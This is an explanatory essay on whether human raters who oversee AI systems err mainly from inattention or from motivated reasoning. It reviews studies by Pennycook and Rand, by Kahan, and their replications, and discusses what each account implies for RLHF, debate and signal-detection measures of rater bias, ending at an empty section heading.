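# Lazy or motivated overseers, and what each implies for scalable oversight

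## Who oversees AI systems, and what would make an overseer lazy or motivated?

AI developers depend on people to judge whether an AI system's answers and arguments are right. A person who does this, whether to train the system or to decide if anyone should act on its work, is an overseer, or judge. Overseers make mistakes. Psychologists disagree about whether people believe false things mainly because they think too little or because they bend their thinking toward conclusions they welcome. This dispute developed around political news, but it matters for AI because a remedy for one kind of mistake could be useless or harmful against the other.

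Suppose a rater, paid by an AI company to grade answers, reads a well-written, four-paragraph reply about whether a state's new minimum-wage law reduced employment. According to the reply, it didn't, because restaurants in the state employed more people a year after the law than before. The argument is flawed because restaurants were hiring everywhere that year, and they hired faster in neighbouring states that had no such law. The reply includes the neighbouring states' figures in its third paragraph, but the rater marks it as correct. Nobody could tell from her verdict alone whether she skimmed the reply and never compared the two sets of figures, or whether she supports the law, liked the conclusion, and found a reason to set the neighbouring states aside.

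### How a verdict becomes training

Raters are numerous and mostly out of sight. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors for this sort of work, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), and several reportedly lost the job because they had used AI tools to do it. A rater who pastes her task into a chatbot is lazy in the psychologists' sense, which describes how little thinking went into a verdict, whatever the reason, but she need not be lazy in the everyday sense. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, records US data workers' complaints of low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training, which in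 sufficient measure would make even a conscientious person skim.

Developers use the verdicts in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater says which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict what raters will prefer. Developers then adjust the original system so that its answers score highly with the reward model, which can grade far more answers than people could read. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) describes an early example, in which researchers trained a reward model on people's ratings of existing summaries and used it to train a program that writes summaries.

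A rater's mistake enters training through the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Developers commonly fit the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If 70% of raters prefer the flawed minimum-wage reply to a sounder one, the flawed reply's fitted score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then pushes the system towards more replies like it. The formula has no term for why the raters chose as they did, so the same 70% preference produces the same gap whether they skimmed the reply or sympathised with it.

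*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not track correctness on research tasks whose results are hard to check, so training directly on human feedback is insufficient. Human judgments still carry information that AI models lack. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 safety-relevant questions to people and to AI models. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the committee was right and the model was wrong. That share would presumably be smaller on everyday work, because Shi and colleagues picked tasks that models find hard, but it is large enough that the human contribution is worth protecting from the raters' own errors.

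Scalable oversight aims to let people judge AI work correctly when the AI knows more than they do. The standard example in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods turn a hard question like this into easier ones that people can judge reliably. A second AI might help a judge look for faults, or two AIs might debate the question in front of her.

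That last arrangement is debate, which Irving and Askell (2019) describe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. The systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge reads the transcript and declares a winner. In their toy example, one system proposes Alaska for a vacation and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge could not have listed all the considerations herself, but she can follow each step. Irving and Askell hypothesize that the most convincing play results in true and useful answers, because an honest debater can expose whatever a dishonest one gets wrong.

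Experimenters can measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. A debate judge can't simply agree, because the two systems contradict each other. In the minimum-wage case, an opponent would presumably point to the neighbouring states' figures. That might be enough for a rater who had skimmed, but a rater who wanted the law to come out well would try to explain those figures away too.

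### Two accounts of a wrong verdict

*Lazy, not biased*, by the psychologists Pennycook and Rand, compares the two explanations for why people believe made-up political news. The inattention account ("lazy") holds that people accept false claims mainly because they do not think enough about them. Pennycook and Rand call this the classical reasoning account, after the old presumption that reasoning supports sound judgement. The motivation account ("motivated") holds that people accept false claims mainly because they want a certain conclusion and reason towards it. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains this view by saying that people reason like lawyers rather than scientists. Each account is a claim about the main cause and allows that the other cause sometimes operates.

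The motivation account has a stronger form, called motivated System 2 reasoning, which Pennycook and Rand trace to the legal scholar Dan Kahan. Many psychologists divide thinking into quick, intuitive processes (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2). On this hypothesis, people use deliberate thinking to support the conclusions they want, so better reasoners end up more biased. This implies that another ten minutes with the minimum-wage reply would have made the rater more confident in her mistaken judgment and given her a better argument for discounting the neighbouring states.

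To test these ideas, researchers usually measure how readily a person thinks twice with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. In one study that Pennycook and Rand cite, 65% of people answered ten cents. The arithmetic is easy, so psychologists take the wrong answer as a sign that the person did not stop to check.

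The two accounts make different predictions about people who do well on the CRT. If inattention is the main problem, these people should be better at telling true claims from false ones, whether or not the claims agree with what they already believe or want to be true. If motivated System 2 reasoning is at work, they should be more likely than others to believe false claims that suit them. Pennycook and Rand's own data on headlines supported the inattention account, but Kahan and colleagues had found that more analytic thinkers were more divided on climate change and gun control.

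The CRT has limits as a measure of oversight. Some of the puzzles reward skill with numbers as well as the habit of checking, which is one reason Pennycook and Rand added puzzles without numbers. Scores on their numerical and non-numerical sets correlated at 0.57, so the sets overlap but aren't interchangeable. The test also measures a general habit, and even a careful person may give a reply no thought at the end of a long shift.

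Laziness and motivation can also combine in a single verdict. Pennycook and Rand cite earlier work in which people argued hard against uncongenial political claims and accepted congenial ones without scrutiny. A rater who behaves like this checks the replies she dislikes and approves the ones she likes with little thought. Her motive affects which replies she checks, but she still approves a bad one because she hasn't thought enough about it, so prompting her to read more closely might well correct the mistake. The stronger motivated-reasoning hypothesis predicts that this prompting would backfire. Much of the practical dispute depends on which kind of motivated rater is more common.

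### Errors with neither cause

Overseers can reach wrong verdicts without being lazy or motivated, most plainly when they lack expertise. Android Authority reported that reviewers of Google's Gemini model had instructions to skip any prompt, for example in coding or mathematics, that they lacked the "critical expertise" to rate. A reviewer who rated such a prompt anyway could read every line carefully and in good faith and still approve a wrong answer. Irving and Askell saw a similar failure in an informal trial, where two human debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson picked the dishonest debater because they had simply misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it.

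A wrong prior belief is easier to mistake for motive. Suppose the rater has no feelings about the minimum wage, but has read in sources she had good reason to trust that laws of this size don't reduce employment. She puts the chance of that at 90%, or odds of nine to one. She then reads the neighbours' figures with care, and judges them three times as likely if the law did reduce employment as if it did not. By the rules of probability, she should divide her odds by three, which leaves three to one, or 75%, so she still sides with the reply's conclusion and is still wrong. She has weighed the evidence correctly and would change her mind with more of it, but from outside she looks just like a partisan who has discounted an awkward fact.

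### How the question reached AI research

Irving and Askell brought these questions into AI safety in 2019. They argued that the success of alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems reliably do what people want, depends partly on human psychology, and that experiments with people could start before the AI systems were ready. When OpenAI announced the paper, it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on the problem full time. Irving and Askell listed cognitive and ethical biases, missing domain knowledge and limited cognitive capacity among the reasons people give wrong answers. They expected people's direct answers to reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgement, which is close to the inattention account.

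Irving and Askell wrote that a judge's motives could affect how biased a debate turns out. Debates could still come out unbiased if a biased judge corrects for her biases when someone points them out. A judge who happily accepts whatever reinforces her bias could make the debates more biased than she was herself, since the debaters learn to win her over. In this view, debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, and would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on.

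Although they did not discuss it, the experiments they recommended are much better suited to detecting inattention than motive. They wanted questions with a known true answer, plausible false answers and a judge who does not know the truth beforehand, and they marked tasks that touch known biases as optional. These conditions are sensible for learning whether debate leads to the truth, but they also favour questions on which the judge has no preferred answer.

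By 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had made human error a research topic in its own right. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and systematic cognitive biases as separate sources of rater error in a training signal. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, May 2026) names five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention and throughput, contested values, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty verifying work beyond one's expertise.

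So the people who set this agenda already treat bias and inattention as different problems, but their "bias" covers more than motive. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and others give examples of distorted feedback: judges are swayed by an irrelevant third option, anchor their estimates on a number seen earlier, or stop at the first answer that seems good enough. A rater could do all of these without having a stake in the outcome, and the last is close to plain inattention.

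### Why the cause matters for design

MIT Sloan noted in its article on Pennycook and Rand's study that if partisan bias caused belief in fake news, a remedy would have to reduce partisanship itself, which is difficult. Getting people to think more is a more modest goal, and a company that employs raters can do a lot to encourage it through pay, pace and instructions.

Suppose such a company doubles the time its raters spend on each reply. It now gets half as many verdicts for the same wages, a loss that UK AISI considers when it asks whether more time to reflect helps or hurts. If the raters were inattentive, the remaining verdicts should be better, which may justify having fewer of them. If the raters are motivated in Kahan's sense, the verdicts will be more biased and come with more persuasive justifications. Raters who lack the expertise will gain little from the extra time, and those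 with a mistaken prior will gain only if they use it to find new evidence.

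## What did the experiments on news headlines and numerical data find?

Kahan's overview *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* draws partly on surveys in which the most analytic people were also the most divided. But surveys measure only what people believe, and the division could arise because analytic people on each side have read more of what their own side publishes. To observe motivated reasoning directly, an experimenter has to give people the same evidence and vary only whether they would like what it implies.

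### Kahan's test of the test

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) asked people to judge the CRT itself. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,750 US adults to resemble the national population, and they took the original three-puzzle version. They averaged 0.65 right answers, and only 13% solved the bat-and-ball puzzle. Kahan then asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. A control group heard only that psychologists believe this. A second group also heard about a study in which people who accept evidence of climate change had outscored people who reject it, and a third heard that the rejecters had done better.

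In the control group, left-leaning and right-leaning participants both rated the test 3.0 on average. Among those who heard that climate sceptics score worse, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. Among those who heard that sceptics score better, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1. Every group had equally thin evidence that the test was valid, so participants seem to have judged it partly by whether its results made their side look good. Both sides did so to about the same degree.

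Kahan next compared people who had solved no puzzles with people who had solved two. About 60% of the sample had solved none, and only a fifth had solved two or more. When participants heard that sceptics score better, the political gap in willingness to call the test valid was 28 percentage points wider among the high scorers, with a margin of error of 19 points. When they heard that sceptics score worse, the gap was only 8 points wider, with a margin of 11, so the true difference could be zero. Kahan took the results to support the view that reflection strengthens motivated reasoning, but noted that the effect appeared in only one of the two conditions.

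A prior belief could produce much of this pattern without any motive. Someone convinced that the climate is changing has a fair reason to doubt a test that rates people who deny it as more open-minded, just as she would doubt a thermometer that read higher in the snow. Reflective people would presumably notice this implication more often, and Kahan expected low scorers to misunderstand the question more. There is also no agreed answer about what the CRT measures, so nobody could mark a participant's reply wrong.

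### One table with two labels

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a problem that does have a right answer. They gave 1,111 US adults a small table of results to interpret. Some participants saw it labelled as a trial of a skin cream, and others saw the same four numbers labelled as data on a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* reproduced one of the skin-cream versions:

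| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Answering correctly requires comparing the proportion of users who got better with the proportion of non-users who did. The cream can seem to have worked because 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, but that comparison ignores what happens to untreated rashes. Comparing the 223 with the 107 who got better without the cream is also misleading, because far more people used it than went without.

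The right method is to compare recovery rates. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (83.6%) who didn't use it. The people who used the cream recovered less often, so on these figures it did harm.

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would always lead to the wrong answer. For other participants, they swapped the column headings. In that version, 75 of the 298 users (25.2%) got better, compared with 21 of the 128 non-users (16.4%), so the cream helped, even though at a glance it seems to have done harm. The rater who approved the minimum-wage reply made the same sort of mistake as someone who compares 223 with 75, because she looked at what happened under the law and neglected what happened without it.

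*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a gun-control version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A quick look suggests that gun control increases crime, which is what many conservatives expect. But the rates support the opposite conclusion, since crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with gun control and 83.6% of those without. Swapping the headings makes the quick answer the one liberals would like and the correct answer the one conservatives would like. Each partisan therefore had an even chance of getting a table in which the correct answer, rather than the tempting wrong one, suited their politics.

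The researchers also measured numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it, with a set of word problems that included the three CRT puzzles. Participants solved 3.7 of the problems on average. Of all answers about the tables, 59% were wrong. When the table was about skin cream, 48% of people in the top half for numeracy answered correctly, as did 75% of those in roughly the top tenth, and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about gun control, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

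The paper became famous for finding a larger partisan gap among more numerate people. Among those who had solved three of the numeracy problems, partisans who found the correct answer congenial were 25 percentage points more likely to give it than partisans who did not. Among those who had solved seven, the gap was 45 points. The difference between the gaps is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 36 points.

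Nearly all of the extra division among highly numerate partisans came from tables whose correct answer suited their politics. On those tables, highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 points more likely to find the correct answer than less numerate ones, and for liberal Democrats the advantage was 32 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantages were 3 and 11 points, both within the margin of error. Averaged over the two kinds of table, numeracy still improved accuracy by about 12 points for the Republicans and 21 or 22 for the Democrats, so the better reasoners made fewer mistakes overall even though they were more biased.

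Kahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with the shortcut. If its answer goes against their side, numerate people do the harder calculation and find that the answer is wrong, while less numerate people can't. If the answer suits their side, both groups stop there. A numerate partisan would then resemble the rater who checks only the replies she dislikes, and a reminder to calculate the rates could plausibly help the partisan. The table is a poor test of the more worrying possibility that careful thought leads people to the wrong answer, because anyone who completes the calculation gets the right answer.

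Kahan and colleagues argue that people often benefit from reasoning this way. One citizen's opinion of gun control has almost no effect on policy, but if it offends her friends, she could lose their trust. The researchers also think such cases are rare, and mention that Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work. If this is right, a rater grading answers on gun policy would face a social pressure that a rater grading answers on antibiotics would not. It is less clear how strong that pressure is when no one the rater knows will see the grade.

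The experiment also had a result that nobody had predicted. After allowing for politics and numeracy, participants were 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban to be ineffective. If so, a shared expectation with no party motive behind it affected accuracy about as much as partisanship did among the less numerate. This makes it harder to be confident that the partisan gap came from what people wanted rather than what they already believed.

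### Headlines and the case for laziness

Pennycook and Rand tested the two accounts using made-up political news headlines. The motivated System 2 reasoning account implied that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) would be more likely to believe false headlines that favored their politics, while the inattention account implied that they would be less likely to.

In January 2017, 802 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines on a four-point scale. The headlines looked like Facebook posts. A third favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and the rest were not political. One false headline reported that a federal court in Pennsylvania had granted authority to remove Donald Trump from office. Participants then took a seven-puzzle CRT and chose between Trump and Hillary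 Clinton. The second study used 24 political headlines and 2,644 people, with extra conservatives to balance the sample.

The results went against motivated System 2 reasoning. Among Clinton supporters, CRT scores correlated with belief in congenial false headlines at −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. Among Trump supporters, the correlation was −0.14 in the second study but only −0.08 in the first, too small to distinguish from zero. Pennycook and Rand also measured discernment, which is how much more accurate a person rates true headlines than false ones. More reflective people had better discernment whichever candidate they supported and whichever party the headline favoured.

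These correlations are modest. Overall, CRT scores correlated with discernment at 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, so they account for roughly 5 to 7% of the differences in discernment between people. Pennycook and Rand reply, fairly, that effects of this size are typical in research on individual differences. But a correlation between a habit of thinking and accuracy doesn't show that thinking too little explains most mistakes, and the title *Lazy, not biased* claims more than the figures support.

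The "not biased" half relies partly on another finding, that participants discerned true from false better among congenial headlines than among uncongenial ones. Pennycook and Rand took this as evidence against motivated reasoning in general. But participants also tended to rate congenial false headlines as more accurate than uncongenial false ones. Someone can discern better among congenial headlines and still lean towards her own side. Suppose she rates uncongenial headlines 1.6 on average when they are false and 2.4 when they are true, and congenial ones 1.8 and 2.8. Her discernment is better for the congenial headlines, at 1.0 against 0.8, but she also gives the false ones higher ratings. Pennycook and Rand thought the lean might come from different prior beliefs about what is plausible, but their data could neither confirm nor exclude this.

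A separate group had rated how likely each of the 44 political headlines was to be true and which party it favoured. More reflective participants believed the implausible headlines less, and the plausible ones somewhat more, than less reflective participants did. The more plausible a headline was, the more positive the link between CRT score and belief in it tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.8 among both candidates' supporters. Partisan slant had no clear correlation with that link.

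This suggests that reflective readers did well because they noticed when a story was hard to believe. Pennycook and Rand suspect that reflection helps much less in fields such as climate science, where lay people don't know what the experts would look for. An overseer may often be in the same position as those lay people. The minimum-wage reply contained nothing absurd, and a rater who checked only whether it sounded plausible could think about it for a while and still approve it.

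### Slanted news, and a replication in Hungary

In *Beyond "fake news"*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) wondered whether motivated reasoning requires claims that are less blatantly false than invented stories, so they added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which report real events in a slanted way. One headline was about a real remark Trump made about his former lawyer, but described the remark only as stupid.

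Ross and colleagues recruited 1,973 Americans through Mechanical Turk and Lucid, a recruitment service that matched its sample to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Everyone saw ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines, with half favouring each party. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge whether each headline described a real event in an accurate and unbiased way, and asked the others whether they would share it. They separated the tasks because judging a headline's accuracy makes people less willing to share false ones.

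Reflective participants were no more likely to accept congenial headlines that were false or hyperpartisan. They were better at telling true headlines from the other kinds in most comparisons, and worse in none. The extra room for interpretation did not produce the pattern that Kahan's theory predicts. The question itself may have helped, since it asked people to look for bias. Kahan had suggested to Pennycook and Rand that explicit questions about accuracy might make participants more objective than they usually are. That would be a serious limitation for a study of how people browse social media, but it matters less for oversight, where raters answer questions about accuracy all day.

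Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, repeated the first of Pennycook and Rand's studies in Hungary. They write that mainstream pro-government media there regularly spread disinformation. Their 991 participants were representative of Hungarian adults who use the internet at least weekly. Some headlines favoured the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, some favoured his opponents, and others were not political.

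The main findings replicated. CRT scores correlated with discernment at 0.27, as in the original study, and reflective people on both sides were no more inclined to believe congenial false headlines. Like Americans, Hungarians were better at discerning congenial headlines than uncongenial ones, but the effect was much weaker. The table shows the American and Hungarian correlations.

| Study and group | CRT and belief in congenial false headlines | CRT and discernment among congenial headlines |
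|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand, study 1, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | 0.28 |
| Study 1, Trump supporters | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Faragó and colleagues, opposition voters | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| Government voters | −0.02 | 0.10 |

The "biased" in the Hungarian title refers to a further finding that reflection improved discernment more among opposition voters than among government voters. Faragó and colleagues write that reflective voters in both camps rated false political headlines as less accurate, but for government voters the correlations were practically zero (−0.02 for pro-Orbán headlines and −0.01 for anti-Orbán ones). Reflection did help the same voters reject false nonpolitical headlines, where the correlation was −0.18.

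So how much reflection helped depended on party. That differs from Kahan's hypothesis, under which reflective government voters should have believed more pro-Orbán fabrications and fewer anti-Orbán ones. Faragó and colleagues think that years of disinformation may have weakened these voters' ability to recognise it, or their motivation to try. A weakened ability resembles a wrong prior more than a motive.

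### Whether skill widens the gap

Other researchers repeated the experiment with the numerical table and mostly did not find that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Peters had replied that the failures might be due to small convenience samples that did not represent typical Americans.

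Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used AmeriSpeak, a panel drawn from a random sample of US households, and confirmed with one of the original authors that it would be representative enough. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study, and registered their plan in advance. Each participant saw one table with the original study's numbers, labelled as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

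A simple formula separates the two things they were testing. Let N be a person's numeracy, and let C be 1 if the correct answer is congenial and 0 if it isn't. Then

probability of a correct answer = a + bN + cC + d(N × C).

Here a is a baseline and b is the benefit of numeracy when the correct answer is uncongenial. N is zero at average numeracy, so c is how much better people of average numeracy do when the correct answer is congenial, and d is how much that advantage grows with numeracy. Kahan and colleagues had found that c and d were both positive, and the motivated System 2 reasoning account requires a positive d.

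Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5 points), but that this advantage did not grow with numeracy. Their estimate of d was 0.002, which is effectively zero. Numeracy helped almost equally with unwelcome and welcome answers, with coefficients of 0.110 and 0.111 respectively.

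On gun control, Kahan's original topic, bias appeared to shrink with numeracy rather than grow. Participants below the median for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer was congenial, while for those above it the difference was 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The contrast between the two groups was itself uncertain, so the result does not establish that numeracy reduces bias about guns. Taxation was the only topic where bias appeared to grow with numeracy, as in the original result, and there too the increase was not statistically significant.

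The researchers had also asked participants what they expected the facts to be, to see whether these expectations explained the partisan advantage. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their expectations, but controlling for this reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. This is better evidence of motive than the earlier experiments offered, though its strength depends on how fully a short questionnaire can capture what someone already believes.

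The 9-point effect is smaller than Kahan's gaps of 25 and 45 points, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Kahan and colleagues compared fairly committed partisans on a single topic, whereas Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over all participants and five topics. Even so, the original study probably overstated how strongly politics affects the typical reader of such a table.

### Later tests

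Two experiments in Britain found the same combination with a different method. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, showed each participant two invented studies of stricter rules on carbon dioxide emissions, one in which the rules worked and one in which they backfired. The evidence was equally strong in both. Participants rated each study from 1 (the rules increase emissions) to 6 (the rules reduce them). An even-handed reader might give 5 to the favourable study and 2 to the unfavourable one. Someone who gives 6 and 3 has shifted both ratings in the rules' favour, and the size of that shift measures the person's bias.

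Participants' biases correlated only weakly with their attitudes, at 0.09 among 556 people and 0.11 in a second study of 1,198. There was weak evidence in the smaller study that the link was stronger among numerate people, but none in the larger one. Numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies they were shown had opposite results. An earlier experiment on mask mandates, using the same design, found a correlation of 0.34, so the strength of the link seems to depend a good deal on the topic.

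The British participants typically spent 73 to 93 seconds reading a table, but only 44 to 58% of their verdicts were correct, when guessing would get about half right. Hutmacher and colleagues take these times as a sign that people were engaged. If so, many of them didn't know how to read the table, rather than skimming it or defending a cause.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested whether help with the arithmetic reduces ideological bias in how people interpret data. They used a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. The first experiment included 974 non-Muslim UK residents, some of whom saw a table about skin cream instead. Those who saw the political table were more accurate when the correct answer fitted their ideology. They then saw the same table again with an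 explanation of how to calculate the answer, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages in the table so that participants didn't have to calculate them, and the bias fell substantially.

People determined to reach the answer they wanted could have dismissed the percentages too, but most apparently didn't. This fits the idea that partisans fall back on what they already think when the work is hard, and accept an unwelcome answer when it is plain. It also suggests that explaining a method to raters may help less than doing the calculation for them. However, Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Baker and others that used tables with easier numbers but no percentages, and there the bias was only slightly smaller.

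Surveys of belief still show a trace of Kahan's pattern. In a study of 470 Americans, Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, found that more analytic conservatives accepted less mainstream science if they placed little value on being rational, but more of it if they valued rationality highly. This is weak evidence, because the underlying interaction between analytic thinking and valuing rationality did not replicate for science beliefs in a second sample of 512. Yilmaz and Ståhl describe a growing consensus that analytic thinking usually improves reasoning, or at least doesn't make bias worse. They also explain how reflective partisans could be further apart without motivated reasoning, because they have more detailed prior beliefs and so respond more differently to new information.

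### Two questions with different answers

People tend to favour congenial answers. The numerical experiments found this repeatedly, on several topics and in two countries, with effects ranging from slight to large. In the headline studies, people also gave higher ratings to made-up headlines that were congenial. It is still unclear how much of this tendency comes from wanting an answer to be true and how much from already believing it.

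The evidence is mostly against Kahan's view that skill makes this bias worse. The best test of the motivated numeracy effect found no sign of it, and none of the headline studies found that reflective people were more willing to believe false headlines that suited their views. But these studies compared people who already differed in skill or habit and did not make anyone think harder, so they can't establish that an ordinary rater would improve by thinking harder.

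An AI company could therefore hire numerate raters without much fear that they would be more partisan, but it should not expect them to be neutral. Suppose that ordinary raters are right 69% of the time when the correct verdict is congenial and 60% when it isn't, and that numerate raters are right 80% and 71% of the time. The gap is 9 points in both groups. If the two kinds of case are equally common, 56% of the ordinary raters' mistakes favour their own side, compared with 59% of the numerate raters' mistakes. With numerate raters, the company would have fewer mistakes in its training data, but a slightly larger proportion of them would favour the rater's own side.

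## How can inattention be told from motivation when both give wrong verdicts?

A company that employs raters sees their verdicts but not their reasons, so it cannot tell from one wrong verdict whether the rater was inattentive or motivated. A few hundred verdicts might be enough, if the company knows which arguments were correct and which conclusions each rater would have welcomed. Psychologists analyse such records with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a judge distinguishes correct items from flawed ones and how readily she accepts items of any kind.

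### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the company mixes arguments whose quality it already knows into a rater's ordinary work. Let H be the share of the correct arguments that she accepts, and F the share of the flawed ones. The theory assumes that every argument leaves her with an impression of how sound it is. Correct arguments leave stronger impressions on average, but the impressions of correct and flawed arguments form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. She accepts any argument whose impression passes a cut-off. Her sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, and her criterion (c) is how far her cut-off lies from the midpoint between them:

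d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.65) is about 0.39, z(0.35) is about −0.39 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A rater who accepts flawed arguments as often as correct ones has a d′ of zero. Her c is negative if she accepts arguments readily and positive if she is hard to persuade.

Now compare two overseers. Each judges equal numbers of correct and flawed arguments, and half of each kind are congenial to her.

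| | Accepts correct arguments | Accepts flawed arguments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A, congenial | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Overseer A, uncongenial | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Overseer B, congenial | 95% | 65% | 1.26 | −1.0 |
| Overseer B, uncongenial | 35% | 5% | 1.26 | +1.0 |

Averaged over the two slants, B accepts 65% of correct arguments and 35% of flawed ones, as A does, so both are right 65% of the time. A company would have to sort the arguments by slant to tell them apart, because their totals are the same.

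A and B need different help. A's criterion is already in the best place, so she can improve only by getting better at telling good arguments from bad. B is already better at that than A, and would be right 74% of the time if she applied a neutral criterion to every argument. To reach that accuracy with her current criteria, B would have to raise her d′ from 1.26 to about 2.0.

A's errors fit the inattention account and B's fit the motivation account, but both patterns could have other causes. A reviewer without the necessary expertise would produce A's figures no matter how hard she concentrated. The rater who checks only the replies she dislikes would differ from both A and B, because her d′ would be lower for arguments she likes than for arguments she dislikes.

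### The dispute over partisan bias

Pennycook and Rand argued against partisan bias as an explanation for belief in fake news, partly because people are better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suit their politics. They repeated the argument in a review of the field, *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021).

In *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, the psychologist Gawronski objected that discernment is the wrong measure of partisan bias. Overseer B's discernment, the difference between her acceptance rates for correct and flawed arguments, is 30 percentage points both when the arguments are congenial (95 minus 65) and when they are uncongenial (35 minus 5). A's is also 30. By this measure B has no partisan bias, yet she accepts flawed congenial arguments 13 times as often as flawed uncongenial ones.

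Gawronski defines partisan bias as a tendency to accept congenial news and dismiss uncongenial news, whether or not it is true. The bias therefore appears in overall belief, meaning how much of the news a person believes regardless of its accuracy. In Pennycook and Rand's own pooled data, from 14 studies with 15,442 participants, congeniality raised overall belief by about 0.70 on a standardised scale. The link between reflection and discernment was about 0.45. Gawronski concluded from these figures that partisan bias clearly plays a major role. The figures do show that the bias is large, but not which of the two causes matters more, because the 0.70 compares congenial with uncongenial headlines while the 0.45 compares more reflective with less reflective people.

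Pennycook and Rand had themselves reported in their review that people believe congenial news more overall, and had likened that measure to bias in signal detection theory. They replied to Gawronski in a letter, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), whose title limits their denial of partisan bias to telling fake news from real. The data support them on that narrower question.

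Gawronski's question also matters to AI developers. B accepts 80% of congenial arguments and 20% of uncongenial ones, so an argument's slant changes her acceptance rate by 60 points, while its correctness changes it by only 30. A reward model trained on her verdicts would learn to reward agreement with her more than correctness.

Research on health claims shows that this is easy to miss. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* found only small links between people's characteristics and their general readiness to accept statements. It also describes a study by Nahon and others that calculated separate criteria for statements supporting and opposing COVID-19 vaccines. The difference between a person's two criteria predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than sensitivity did.

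### Thirty-one experiments, reanalysed

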